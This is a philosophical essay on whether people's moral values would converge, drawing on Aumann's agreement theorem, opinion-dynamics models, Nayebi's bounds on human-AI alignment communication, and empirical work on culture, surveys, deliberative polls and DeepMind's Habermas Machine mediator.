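In his proof, Aumann represented a person's information by sorting the possible states of the world into groups. The person knows which group the actual state is in, but can't tell the states within a group apart. Suppose two people have common knowledge that her probability for an event is q₁ and his is q₂. Then some set of states, commonly known to contain the actual one, is made up entirely of whole groups of hers, and her probability would be q₁ in each of them. The event's probability given the whole set is an average of these equal numbers, so it is also q₁. The set is also made up entirely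 of whole groups of his, so by the same reasoning the probability is q₂. If the two people share a prior, the event has only one probability given that set, so q₁ equals q₂. This last step would fail if their priors differed.

### How exchanging probabilities leads to agreement

Suppose the government picks one of four towns at random for a trial of paid kidney donation. Nadia and Tom agree that towns 1 and 4 would supply enough sellers and that towns 2 and 3 would not, so each starts with a probability of 1/2 that the trial will find enough. The government draws town 1. One official tells Nadia whether the town is in the north (1 or 2) or the south (3 or 4), and another tells Tom only whether it is town 4. Each knows which question the other got an answer to. Nadia knows that the town is 1 or 2, so her probability is still 1/2. Tom knows that it is 1, 2 or 3, so his is 1/3.

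1. Nadia says "1/2". She would have said the same if the town had been in the south, so Tom learns nothing.
2. Tom says "1/3". He would have said "1" if it had been town 4, so they now both know that it isn't. Nadia knew this already and stays at 1/2.
3. Nadia says "1/2" again. If the official had told her "south", she would now know that it was town 3 and would have said "0". Tom infers that the town is in the north, and moves to 1/2.

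Nadia and Tom now agree, although each has told the other only a number. The probabilities come from an example Aumann used to show why common knowledge matters. Before they spoke, Nadia's probability was 1/2 and Tom's was 1/3, even though each could already work out the other's. But Tom didn't know whether Nadia knew his probability.

In *We Can't Disagree Forever* (1982), Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that exchanges of this kind always end in agreement if the two people share a prior and each has only finitely many possible pieces of information. They also showed that the two can keep repeating different probabilities, neither changing their own, for any finite number of rounds before they suddenly agree.

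Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis later went further in *Rational Dialogues* (2023), proving that almost any finite series of announced probabilities could be the start of a rational exchange. For example, two people could agree on 1/4 for several rounds and then both jump to 3/4. The only exception is a series in which one person announces complete certainty and the other doesn't immediately agree. So a transcript of a long disagreement about probabilities can't show that the two people will never agree, just as Sen thought no series of questions could show a value judgement to be basic.

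Agreement also doesn't mean that people have pooled all their information. Suppose two people each toss a fair coin, see only their own result, and want to know whether the coins match. Each says the probability is 1/2, and would have said so whatever they saw. They agree at once and learn nothing from each other, although they could have answered the question by describing their coins.

### Agreeing about what will happen

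Stevenson's sympathetic man and cold man could go through such an exchange and still disagree about poor relief. Suppose they both come to think relief has a 70% chance of ending hunger among the unemployed. Each man scores the possible results, with no relief set at 0. The sympathetic man gives relief a 10 if it ends hunger and −2 if it fails. The cold man doesn't think ending hunger is worth the effort, so he gives relief −1 if it ends hunger and −2 if it fails.

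The sympathetic man's expected score for relief is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 2 = 6.4, so he supports it. The cold man's is −0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 2 = −1.3, so he opposes it. Better information wouldn't make them agree. If both became certain that relief would work, their scores would be 10 and −1, further apart than before.

Aumann's theorem concerns only the 70%. The two men could also exchange information about their scores until each knew exactly how much the other cared about hunger. They would then agree in their beliefs about each other's attitudes, but the cold man can know exactly how much the sympathetic man cares without caring any more himself. The theorem therefore does not apply to disagreement in attitude.

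### Is "this is wrong" an event?

A cognitivist can reply that "selling kidneys is wrong" is true or false, so people can give it a probability. Suppose Nadia gives it 0.9 and Tom gives it 0.2 after they have told each other everything else they know. If they are Bayesians and these numbers are common knowledge, Aumann's theorem implies that they had different priors. To argue for convergence from the theorem, the cognitivist would need to show that rational people start with the same priors about morality. But Nadia and Tom's disagreement may be nothing more than a difference in those priors.

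Different priors often matter little in factual disputes, because evidence eventually outweighs them. Suppose Nadia begins with a probability of 0.5 that a drug is dangerous and Tom with 0.1. They see a series of independent test results, and they agree that each is four times as likely if the drug is dangerous as if it is safe. After one result, Nadia's probability is 0.8 and Tom's is about 0.31. After five, both are above 0.99.

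This works only because they agree how strongly each result counts, and that agreement is part of their priors. People in moral disputes often lack it. Nadia may treat the revulsion many people feel at the sale of organs as evidence that it is wrong, because she thinks fewer people would feel revulsion if it were permissible. Tom may think they would feel it either way, because people are squeamish about surgery. If so, he should stay at 0.2 however many people share the reaction. And if, as Wright's point about the frozen pond suggests, the wrongness of an act explains little apart from people's moral reactions, Nadia and Tom have little other evidence to turn to.

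The economist John Harsanyi argued that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. Aumann noted that his theorem might count against this view, since people who respect each other's opinions often disagree about probabilities. But he didn't think such disagreements were conclusive evidence, because these people may suspect each other of systematic biases. He added that trying to reconcile two people's probabilities makes sense if they are implicitly exchanging information, but not if their priors differ innately. He wasn't writing about ethics, but this last remark applies well to moral disagreements that come from temperament or upbringing.

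Treating all possibilities equally doesn't give a single rational prior for moral claims, because the result depends on how one lists the possibilities. If they are "wrong" and "not wrong", selling kidneys has a 1/2 probability of being wrong. If they are three moral theories, two of which imply it is wrong, the probability is 2/3. Choosing the list means deciding which moral views deserve to be taken seriously. Rationality in the thin sense doesn't settle that, and settling it in the thick sense would require arguing about ethics.

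The theorems are harder to apply if basic moral truths, like those of arithmetic, could not have been false, as many realists think. In a standard probability model, whatever holds in every possible state has a probability of 1 from the start, so perfectly rational people would already agree on these truths. To represent doubt about them, we have to add states in which they are false, and the laws of probability don't determine how likely those states are.

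The mere fact that Tom disagrees might still give Nadia a good reason to become less confident. Perhaps she would have started with his prior if she had grown up in his family, and she has no reason to think her own parents knew more about ethics. But Tom's parents taught him that people own their bodies and may do what they like with them, and Nadia may regard this as a bad moral education. To decide how far to move toward Tom's view, she has to decide how much to trust him on the very question they disagree about.

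### Averaging other people's views

The statistician Morris DeGroot proposed a model in 1974 in which people reach agreement without sharing priors, and the philosopher Keith Lehrer and the mathematician Carl Wagner later presented such a model as an account of rational consensus. Each person's view is a number. Each person also divides a total weight of 1 among the members of the group, including herself, according to how much she respects their judgement. In every round, she replaces her view with the weighted average of everybody's views:

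xᵢ(t + 1) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t)

Here xⱼ(t) is person j's view in round t, and wᵢⱼ is the weight person i gives to person j.

Suppose one person starts at 0.2 and gives weight 0.7 to his own view and 0.3 to the other person's. The other starts at 0.8 and gives weight 0.2 to his view and 0.8 to her own. After one round he is at 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.38, and she is at 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68. After two rounds they are at 0.47 and 0.62. The gap halves each round, and both approach 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.56. Her starting view has more influence on the result than his because she gives his view less weight than he gives hers.

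Hegselmann and Krause (2002), in *Opinion dynamics and bounded confidence*, call this the classical model of consensus formation. A group in it will reach a single view from any starting point if and only if, after some number of rounds, everyone's view depends at least partly on the same person's starting view. The influence can be indirect, as when I listen to you and you listen to her. The condition fails if the group consists of two camps that give each other no weight, or if two people each give all their weight to the other, because they then swap views forever.

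Convergence doesn't require mutual respect. If the woman in the example gave no weight to the man's view, she would stay at 0.8, and he would gradually move all the way to her view. A group can therefore converge because one member refuses to listen, and it would be odd to call that agreement the result of reasoning together.

Lehrer and Wagner defended averaging by arguing that a person who claims to respect others' judgement but keeps her own view unchanged is in effect giving them a weight of zero. This is a fair challenge to someone who says she takes her opponents seriously but never changes her view. However, a person can take her opponents seriously by examining their arguments, and may reasonably keep her view if she finds the arguments bad.

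Even on factual questions, averaging can give the wrong answer. Aumann gives an example in which two people think every possible bias of a coin is equally likely, and each sees a different toss. If one sees heads and the other sees tails, their probabilities for heads on the next toss are 2/3 and 1/3. When they exchange these numbers, both move to 1/2, which is also the average. But if both see heads, each starts at 2/3, learns from the other's number that there was a second head, and should move to 3/4. If they averaged, they would stay at 2/3.

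The more important question is whether rationality requires people to give any weight to other people's views about values. I can judge how much to trust a weather forecaster by comparing her forecasts with the weather, but I have no similar record for a person's moral judgement. If I counted how often someone had been right about ethics, I would be using my own moral views to decide, so I would mostly give weight to people who already agree with me.

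A cognitivist who thinks that careful people have some ability to recognise moral truths has a reason to give weight to other careful people's views. A non-cognitivist has less reason to, because on his view the cold man's indifference doesn't measure anything, so the sympathetic man has no obvious reason to correct his own attitude by it. The sympathetic man may still want to defer to others because he values humility or living peacefully with them, but that relies on an attitude the cold man may not share. In the thin sense of rationality, either man can give the other's attitude no weight without contradicting himself.

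If the numbers are the income tax rates that two people want, an agreed rate of 56% may be only a compromise. Their values would have converged if, after the averaging, each wanted 56% for its own sake. The model is consistent with either outcome.

### Listening only to people who are close

In the classical model, people keep the same weights however far apart their views are. Hegselmann and Krause also studied a model in which people give weight only to views close to their own. In the simplest version, everyone takes a plain average of all the views within a certain distance of theirs, including their own. Lorenz (2007), in *Continuous Opinion Dynamics under Bounded Confidence*, surveys such models and notes that Deffuant and colleagues independently introduced one in 2000.

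Suppose six people hold views at 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.8, 0.9 and 1, and in each round everyone moves to the average of all views within 0.25 of their own, including their own. The three lower views are all within 0.2 of one another, so after one round all three people are at 0.1. The three higher ones meet at 0.9 in the same way. The two camps are now 0.8 apart, so nobody moves again. If the threshold is 0.65 from the start, the people at 0.2 and 0.8 also count each other's views, which begins to draw the two camps together, and all six are at 0.5 after three rounds.

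In the first case, all six people are willing to change their minds and average honestly with everyone they consider worth hearing, but the two camps still disagree for ever. This doesn't establish that rational people can disagree for ever, because it may be irrational to ignore people just because their views are far from our own. On factual questions this looks like a mistake, since the people furthest from us may have evidence we lack.

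On questions of value, the distance between someone's view and our own can be a better reason to ignore it. If somebody sees nothing wrong with torturing people for amusement, most of us would for that reason not consult him about ethics, and few would think fairness requires moving a little towards the coherent Caligula's view. But everyone, including Caligula, can use the same reasoning, and it gives us no neutral way to decide how different a view must be before it can be ignored. Whether the group comes to agree then depends on where its members start and how different a view they are willing to consider.

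The models also represent every view as a point on a single line. But Nadia and Tom might be close on whether the poor should bear medical risks and far apart on whether people own their bodies. In that case, it isn't clear whether they should listen to each other about kidneys.

### Nayebi's model of human–AI agreement

In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2025) uses Aumann's approach to ask how much communication it would take to align AI systems with people. In the model, N agents, some human and some AI, consider M objectives, such as honesty, privacy and avoiding harm. Each objective has a set of possible states of the world and a function that scores each state from 0 to 1. The agents don't know which state is actual. They exchange messages until any two agents' expected scores for each objective differ by at most a small amount ε, with only a small probability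 δ of failing to get this close.

The agents in Nayebi's main results are honest, perfect Bayesians with unlimited computing power. Each knows what kind of information the others have, but they don't have to start with the same prior. Nayebi chose such favourable assumptions because if agreement takes too much communication even for these agents, it should be at least as hard for real people and machines.

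The published version, Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, contains several lower bounds on the communication required in the worst case:

- Whatever method the agents use, there are cases in which the number of bits they must exchange grows at least in proportion to M N² log(1/ε). Doubling the number of objectives doubles this amount, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it, because every pair has to agree.
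- Suppose that each bit can shift the agents' beliefs only by a limited factor, and that they first establish a common prior by a particular standard method. Then the amount grows at least in proportion to M N² [Dν + log(1/ε)], where D is the smallest number of states for any objective and ν measures how far apart the agents' priors are.
- Agents who learn about one another by sampling may need a number of samples that grows exponentially with D, if what matters is a very rare state.

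D can be enormous, since a situation described by fifty yes-or-no features has about 10¹⁵ possible states. Nayebi also gives an upper limit, so agreement is always possible in the end in his model. For unlimited agents, this limit grows with M N² D plus a term that depends on M, N, ε and δ. He concludes that encoding "all human values" in AI systems is intractable, and that developers should settle on a small set of objectives instead.

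That conclusion depends on M being very large, as it would be if almost every situation needed its own objective. With five objectives and a few agents, the first bound is modest. The bound also has little to do with conflicting values. In the 2025 version, Nayebi proves it for agents who all share the same uniform prior, so it comes from the need to spread information among them.

The claim that agents can begin with different priors is more relevant to moral disagreement. In Nayebi's procedure, agents exchange messages and rule out states until a single prior would fit all their current beliefs, and then they adopt it. This can work when the messages carry information about which state is actual. It is hard to see how it could work when Nadia and Tom disagree only about whether selling kidneys is wrong and neither has private evidence about it. Her 0.9 and his 0.2 rule out no states, and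 no single prior would give both numbers, so they have no shared prior to adopt.

Nayebi's agents also all estimate the *same* function for each objective. The 2025 version describes the AI as aligning to a function that the human already prefers. This is a reasonable model of an AI learning what one person wants, which is a factual question about that person. If Nadia and Tom want different things, we could treat their preferences as two objectives, each with its own function. Everyone, including the AI, might then agree exactly on how well a kidney market would score on each function. But someone would still have to decide which function the AI should follow, or how to combine them, perhaps by a voting rule.

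## What happens to people's values through deliberation and over time?

Whether Nadia and Tom would ever want the same thing depends partly on what people are like, and social scientists have some evidence about that, though none of it comes from ideal conditions. At best, researchers can give people some of the facts they lack, bring opponents together, or find people who have already reflected more than most, and then see how much disagreement remains.

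Most surveys measure people's views on policies, and a new fact can change someone's view of a policy without changing his values. For example, a man might come to support poor relief because he learns that it prevents riots.

### Do cultures differ in their basic values?

Richard Brandt studied the ethics of the Hopi people of Arizona. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his 1954 book reported differences in basic moral attitudes between the Hopi and white Americans that he thought their other beliefs could not explain. In his best-known example, Hopi children caught birds, tied strings to their legs and played with them roughly, often until the birds died, and adults saw little wrong with it. Brandt looked for a factual belief that would account for this, such as that birds feel no pain or get some reward after death, but didn't find one.

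Brandt was right to look for a hidden disagreement about facts, which would have made the moral disagreement much less interesting. But he relied on interviews, and it is hard to prove by interview that no such disagreement exists. Michele Moody-Adams argued in 1997 that outsiders can hardly be sure they understand an act in the same way as the people they are studying. She also objected to treating a culture as if it had one moral view. Even if Brandt was right about the Hopi adults he spoke to, he had recorded what they thought before anyone had argued with them. The same was true of the white Americans, who might have struggled to justify how they treated their chickens.

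A later example has more data behind it. Some kinds of violence were more common among white people in the American South than in the North. In a 1996 book, the psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett attributed the difference to a "culture of honor", which permits harsh responses even to minor insults. Many early settlers in the South came from herding societies, such as those in Scotland, where a man known for violent revenge was less likely to have his cattle stolen.

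In one of Cohen and Nisbett's experiments, an assistant bumped into male students from the North and South at the University of Michigan and swore at them. Cortisol, a hormone associated with stress, rose by 79% in the insulted southerners and 33% in the insulted northerners. The researchers also sent employers around the country letters from an invented job applicant who had killed a man in a fight over his fiancée, and the replies from the South were more sympathetic.

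John Doris, Alexandra Plakias and Stephen Stich argue that the difference in how northerners and southerners view insults could well survive ideal conditions. The two groups live in the same country and have access to much the same information, and it is hard to name a fact about insults that only one group knows. The philosophers call their conclusion tentative and accept that there are other ways to explain the difference.

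One such explanation is that people in the two regions have not reflected enough. Simon Fitzpatrick and others point out that Cohen and Nisbett did not ask anybody to work their views into a coherent system, so nobody knows whether the difference would remain if people tried. This seems right, and it matters more given the history of the culture of honour. Violent revenge made some sense for herdsmen who had no police to call. If their descendants no longer herd but have kept the attitude, they may have inherited it rather than thought it through, and some of them might give it up if they did think about it. Others might decide that a person who lets insults pass lacks self-respect, and it isn't obvious what argument would change their minds.

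The experiments also differ in how closely their measures reflect moral judgement. A rise in cortisol shows that an insult upset a man, but he may think his own anger is childish. The employers' letters are closer to a moral judgement, because the writers were deciding how much blame the applicant deserved for killing someone who had humiliated him. But two employers who agree about the importance of honour might still disagree about whether he would be dangerous to hire.

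### Did moral argument bring people to agree in the past?

Smith's 1994 case for convergence relied on history. He observed that people once disagreed about slavery, workers' rights, women's rights and democracy as stubbornly as they now disagree about other things, and that argument helped to end those disagreements. If that has been the general tendency, we have some reason to expect it to continue.

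Hassan, in *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, describes how other realists have developed the idea. Brink noted that when people's attitudes to such practices have changed after informed reflection, they have nearly always changed from approval to disapproval. Michael Huemer thinks moral opinion has been moving in a liberal direction for millennia, and faster in the last two centuries, on questions as different as war, torture, slavery and votes for women. He thinks slavery ended because it was unjust and people came to see that it was.

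Hassan accepts, for the sake of argument, that people agree about morality more than they used to. He objects that this supports Smith only if people changed their minds because they recognised good arguments, and they often change their minds for other reasons. They may be swayed by a speaker's eloquence or good looks, or be afraid of standing out. In an experiment from the 1930s by the psychologist Muzafer Sherif, people watched a spot of light that seemed to move in a dark room. Their accounts of the movement differed widely at first, but grew more alike when they had to describe it in front of one another.

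Conquest and trade can have the same effect on a much larger scale. From the seventh century, non-Muslims under Muslim rule could keep their religion if they paid a special tax, so they had a financial reason to convert. Converts' descendants grew up with the new norms and came to hold them sincerely. Danish nobles in the tenth century also had non-theological reasons to become Christian, because they feared German armies and could see how rich their Christian neighbours were. More recently, people all over the world have started buying the same phones and trainers without reasoning their way to the same preferences.

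Slavery is the realists' favourite example, but historians have long disagreed about why it ended. Eric Williams argued in 1944 that Britain turned against the slave trade as its sugar colonies became less valuable. Seymour Drescher replied in 1977 that the colonies were still thriving when Parliament banned the trade in 1807, so abolition went against Britain's economic interests. If Drescher is right, moral argument was probably a major cause of abolition in Britain. But the British then used treaties, naval patrols and sometimes gunfire to make other countries give up the trade, and in what is now Haiti the slaves had already freed themselves by revolt. So even here, argument may explain why some people changed their minds but not why nearly everyone now agrees that slavery is wrong.

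Realists can reply that a list of separate causes doesn't explain the pattern. It would be a remarkable coincidence if fear of dissent in one place, taxes in another and gunboats in a third had all pushed opinion in the same direction. Shaun Nichols, who isn't a realist, agrees that critics need to explain the whole trend. He proposes that norms are more likely to survive if they fit people's emotions. Most people recoil from the sight of suffering, so a rule against cruelty has an advantage over a rule that permits it, and over the centuries such rules accumulate. Hassan adds Nietzsche's theory that the weak adopted values such as equality and compassion to protect themselves from the strong. If so, we would expect equality to spread to more areas of life as people found new uses for it.

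An argument to the best explanation can survive a rival that is merely possible, so Hassan is wrong to think that the mere possibility of these explanations defeats Smith's argument. Nichols himself complains that we have too many good stories about the origins of norms and too little historical evidence to choose between them. But Smith has to show that his explanation is better than its rivals, because he wants to use past agreements to predict what people would agree on if nobody were ignorant, biased or under pressure. He can't do that until he knows which of those agreements came from argument. Sobel says that Smith's case would have to persuade us that facts and logic mattered most in this history, and that "force, guile, and a shared thick moral vocabulary" mattered less.

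Hassan is writing about realism, but the rival explanations also have different implications for convergence. If conquest produced our agreement about slavery, we have no reason to expect the same agreement among people who were never conquered. But if Nichols is right, people with similar emotions might well end up with similar norms under ideal conditions, even if there are no moral facts. Human nature would then provide the kind of pull that Forethought's random walk lacked. Hassan's paper therefore weakens the argument for realism more than it weakens the hope that human beings would come to agree.

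Our choice of examples is also a problem. Slavery and votes for women come to mind because most of us regard those disputes as over. A list of today's disputes would include abortion, euthanasia and the treatment of animals, and would suggest much less convergence. To measure the general tendency, a historian would have to pick moral disputes from some past date without knowing how they ended, then count how many had been settled, how many were still open, and how many new ones had started.

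### Are countries' values moving together?

The World Values Survey has questioned representative samples in many countries since 1981, so there is no need to rely on hand-picked cases for the last forty years. Forty of its questions about values appeared in all seven rounds up to 2022, and 406,185 people answered them in the 76 countries that took part more than once. Countries' average answers moved further apart on 27 of the forty questions, the opposite of what should have happened if industry, trade and global media were bringing people's values together.

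Countries' values diverged most on questions about personal freedom and obedience. The spread between countries, measured as the standard deviation of their average answers, grew by 141% for whether homosexuality is justifiable, 94% for prostitution and 61% for euthanasia. Between each country's first and latest surveys, the share of people who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan.

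Growing richer doesn't seem to have changed values in the same way everywhere. In both Canada and Hong Kong, income per person rose from about $25,000 in 2000 to about $50,000 in 2020. On a scale from 0 to 1, Canadians' average view of whether homosexuality is justifiable rose from 0.49 to 0.74 over that period, while Hong Kong's rose from 0.29 to 0.44. Both populations became more accepting, but the gap between them grew by half.

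The divergence in values between countries may be temporary. *Cultures and Persons* describes earlier work that found emancipative values, which put individual freedom ahead of obedience, rising in almost every country sampled, fastest in knowledge economies and slowest in traditional ones. These different speeds could drive countries apart for a time even if they were all moving towards the same values. In the 33 countries with data for each decade, values were further apart in the 2000s than in the 1990s, but no further apart in the 2010s, as we might expect if the slower countries were beginning to catch up. However, Pakistan's answers on obedience moved against the general trend, as did some other countries' answers on other questions. Countries have also become more like their neighbours while diverging from the rest of the world, which suggests convergence on several sets of values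 rather than one.

These results are evidence against convergence in actual populations, at least over a few decades, but they provide very little evidence about whether values would converge under ideal conditions. Some of the governments involved censor foreign media, and most of the people surveyed have never discussed euthanasia with anyone from another continent. The questions also mix beliefs with values. Someone who says that suicide is never justifiable may think God punishes it, and could be persuaded to change her answer without changing what she cares about. And because the survey draws a new sample each time, a shift in a country's average doesn't show that any individual has changed her mind, since young people may have replaced old ones.

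### Do philosophers agree more than other people?

Philosophers' failure to agree about ethics already counted somewhat against Parfit's hope of convergence. David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2020 PhilPapers Survey, in which 1,785 philosophers took part, shows how far apart they are. About 37% accepted or leaned towards virtue ethics, which starts from what a good person would be like. About 32% favoured deontology, on which some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results, and about 31% favoured consequentialism, on which only the results matter. No theory came close to a majority, even though philosophers could choose more than one.

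The philosophers agreed somewhat more about cases than about theories. Asked about a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone switches it to a track where it will kill one, 63% said one ought to switch it and 13% said one ought not. When the only way to save the five was to push a man off a footbridge into the trolley's path, 56% were against pushing him and 22% were for it. So philosophers probably differ less about how people should behave than their disagreement over theories suggests, since two of them can agree that nobody should push the man but disagree about why.

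The agreement among experts is only weak evidence for Parfit's idea that the rival traditions are climbing the same mountain. If the majority is right, a fifth of the experts are wrong about whether to kill someone. A single survey also can't show whether the experts agree because of their training or because most of them already felt that way before they had read any philosophy.

How much weight philosophers' disagreement deserves depends on how close they come to ideal conditions. Brian Leiter thinks their disagreement is especially telling, but it is hard to check whether someone has reflected *well*. Philosophers are supposed to bring their principles and their judgements about cases into a coherent whole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that descriptions of this method are rather vague and that some philosophers reject it altogether. Partly for this reason, the encyclopedia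 says it is premature to estimate confidently how much disagreement is permanent.

Philosophers have an incentive to disagree. They make their names by defending distinctive positions and are unlikely to get jobs by agreeing with their rivals. They have also spent years thinking of replies to their rivals' objections. This may make them both better informed than other people and harder to persuade, so their continuing disagreement is probably weaker evidence that disagreement about values can be permanent than their expertise suggests.

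### What can a weekend of discussion change?

Experiments on deliberation have an advantage over history and surveys because researchers can control what participants read and whom they talk to, and can compare them with people who did not take part. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes the best-known recent experiment, "America in One Room", which brought 526 registered voters from across the United States to Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019. All but three stayed to the end.

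The participants read briefing papers that advisers with opposing views had checked for balance. They discussed immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy in groups of about thirteen, each with a neutral moderator. They also put questions to panels of experts who disagreed. Nobody asked them to reach a consensus. Before and after deliberating, they privately rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). A control group of 844 voters answered the same questions without taking part.

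Democrats and Republicans began at opposite ends on 26 of the proposals, and after the weekend their average ratings were closer on 22 of them. On 19, either the narrowing was statistically significant or both parties had ended up on the same side. The control group hardly changed. The share of Republicans who wanted to admit fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%, and Democrats' support for giving every newborn child a government bond fell from 62% to 21%. Each party's feelings towards the other warmed by 13 or 14 points on a scale of 0 to 100. In 2021, the organisation that recruited the participants helped to run an online version about climate and energy with over 900 people, and opinions converged in a similar way, according to NORC's *America in One Room*.

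These are large changes for one weekend, but most of the disagreement survived. Averaged across the published figures for the 26 proposals, the gap between the parties fell from about 3.9 points to about 3.0. On a Green New Deal, the parties ended up slightly further apart than they had started. Their ratings moved significantly closer on only five of the 21 proposals where they had been less sharply opposed. Fishkin and colleagues had expected deliberation to have the most effect where the parties were furthest apart, because they think partisans begin with extreme opinions as a result of hearing only one side. If they are right, the weekend corrected a defect in how people had formed their opinions, and further weekends might not close the gap at the same rate.

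It is harder to say whether anybody's values changed. The questionnaire asked about policies and parties, and many of the reasons people gave were factual. Democrats worried about how much the more ambitious programmes would add to the national debt, and whether a $15 minimum wage suited places with low living costs. Someone who drops a policy for reasons like these may care about the poor as much as ever. The change in views on refugees and immigration could be different. Many participants had relatives or acquaintances who were in the country illegally, and talked about them in the groups. This may have given others new information about how such people live, or made them care more. Stevenson would have called the second effect persuasion, but we can't tell the two effects apart from the ratings.

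Information alone probably wasn't enough, though. In some earlier experiments of this kind, researchers gave one group only the briefing materials, and those people changed their opinions little or not at all. They may have skimmed the materials, or dismissed them easily because no opponent was there to press the point. Whatever the reason, these results suggest that giving people the relevant materials isn't enough to give them "full information."

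Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, followed up with the same people. Ten months after the weekend, their policy views had largely returned to where they began, and any remaining change was no longer distinguishable from changes in the control group. But shortly before the 2020 election, participants preferred Joe Biden to Donald Trump by 28.2 percentage points, compared with 3.8 in the control group. The researchers attribute this lasting difference to deliberation having made participants more politically engaged.

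The return to old opinions may mean that the agreement was superficial, since a person who had really come to value something new would presumably still value it the following summer. But the participants had also gone home to their usual friends and news sources in the middle of an exceptionally bitter campaign, which could explain the change. If we want to know what people would think under good conditions, their answers at the end of the weekend are better evidence than their answers after ten months of much worse ones. However, people leaving a friendly event may also give more generous answers than usual. The follow-up doesn't show which set of answers was closer to what they cared about.

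### Why do some groups become more extreme?

An experiment in Colorado had nearly the opposite result. Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, brought together 63 people from two cities to discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. The groups from Boulder, which is mostly liberal, became more liberal on all three issues, while the groups from Colorado Springs, which is mostly conservative, became more conservative. After talking, people agreed more with the others in their own group, and the two cities were further apart.

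The usual explanation has two parts. In a group of liberals, most of the arguments people raise will be liberal, so each member hears several new reasons for what she already believed and few against it. People also compare themselves with those around them, and someone who likes to think of herself as concerned about the climate may take a stronger position when she finds that everyone else is at least as concerned.

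Sunstein (2000) had already noticed that Fishkin's groups don't systematically become more extreme, and attributed this to their unusual setting, in which people receive materials presenting competing claims on each issue. The mixed membership must help as well. So the two experiments are compatible. In Dallas, people met their opponents and heard a balanced set of arguments, while in Colorado they did neither, and opinion moved in whichever direction the new arguments pointed. The two Colorado cities ended up much like the separate camps in Hegselmann and Krause's model.

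Both experiments fell short of ideal discussion. *Deliberative Distortions?* treats deliberation as a matter of degree, with the highest degree being Habermas's unattainable ideal, in which every argument is heard and answered. The Dallas weekend came closer to that ideal than the Colorado meetings did. If agreement rises as discussion improves, that modestly supports convergence. But the two experiments differed in their issues, participants and questionnaires, so they are poor evidence of such a trend, and even poorer evidence of what ideal discussion would produce.

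The Colorado study also suggests that agreement within a group is weaker evidence of truth than it may seem. In both Boulder and Colorado Springs, sincere people exchanged reasons and grew closer in their views, but the two cities' groups moved in opposite directions. Someone who had watched only the Boulder meetings might have concluded that reason was bringing everyone to the truth.

### Agreement with the help of an AI mediator

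Michael Henry Tessler, Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at Google DeepMind built an AI system called the Habermas Machine to help groups find common ground, and described it in *Science* in 2024. Each member of a small group privately writes an opinion on a question such as whether Britain should lower its voting age. A language model drafts several statements that might represent the whole group's views. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to pick the best ones. The members rate these and criticise the winning statement, and the system revises it.

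In experiments with 5,734 participants in Britain, people preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. They also rated the machine's statements as clearer and less biased. Afterward, group members' views on the question were often closer together. The same pattern appeared in a virtual citizens' assembly that was demographically representative of the United Kingdom.

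The participants in Dallas met, talked and questioned experts, whereas people using the Habermas Machine typed their views and read the system's summary of everyone's contributions. Nobody could dominate the discussion by being loud, and nobody had to back down in front of others. But they had less chance to ask one another what they meant, and they received little new information about the policies.

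The group statement is weak evidence about values, because the system was looking for wording that people would endorse. Suppose it proposes to Nadia and Tom that "any change in the law on kidneys should protect vulnerable people". Both can sign this, Nadia because she thinks it rules out a market, and Tom because he thinks it rules out leaving patients to die on the waiting list. Good mediators are skilled at finding such wording, and it can be very useful to people who have to live together, but here it would hide the difference in values without removing it.

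The changes in people's own opinions are more interesting, since they suggest that reading a fair account of the other side can change someone's mind. People might also have changed their minds because they had just seen what most of the group thought. The researchers found that successful statements included minority views but still respected the majority's position, so a member of the minority was in effect reading a tactfully worded message that most people disagreed with her. To separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of knowing the majority's view, researchers could give some groups a statement that reported the arguments equally well without revealing which side had more support.

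### How could a study detect permanent disagreement?

A study can at most track how disagreement changes as conditions get closer to ideal, and a single weekend of discussion isn't enough for this. Suppose that two groups each begin with a 6-point gap between opposing sides on some question, and that one weekend narrows the gap to 4 in both. They meet twice more. In the first group the gap falls to 3 and then 2.5, with each weekend achieving half as much as the one before, so it seems to be heading for 2. In the second it falls to 2.7 and then 1.8, with each weekend removing a third of what is left, so it seems to be heading for zero. Only the later meetings suggest that the first group has a disagreement that more of the same discussion won't end.

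A different kind of discussion might still narrow the disagreement. The researchers could vary the conditions across groups, giving some more time, better evidence or the chance to live for a while among the people a policy affects. If the gap levels off lower under each improved condition, the disagreement was probably just unresolved. If it levels off at about 2 in all of them, there is reason to suspect that the disagreement is more persistent.

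Researchers would also need to measure beliefs and values separately. One way is to vary the facts within the question, as Tom did when he questioned Nadia. The researchers could ask Nadia and Tom to suppose that a kidney market would save a thousand lives a year, harm fifty sellers and lead nobody to sell out of poverty, and then ask whether the law should allow it. If they now agree, their original dispute was at least partly about what a market would do. If they still disagree, the researchers can change the numbers and see which ones matter to each of them. People don't always believe what they are asked to suppose, so the researchers should also ask whether they did.

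The same method can show whether an apparent change of values is real. Suppose that after a month of discussion Nadia says she now thinks people may do what they like with their own bodies. If her values have changed, she should also judge differently in cases nobody has mentioned, such as paid drug trials or dangerous sports. If only her answer about kidneys has changed, she has probably changed her mind about a policy or grown tired of arguing. The researchers could repeat the questions a year later to see whether the change lasted. To find out how much of the agreement is conformity, they could also mislead some groups about what the majority thinks and explain the deception afterwards.

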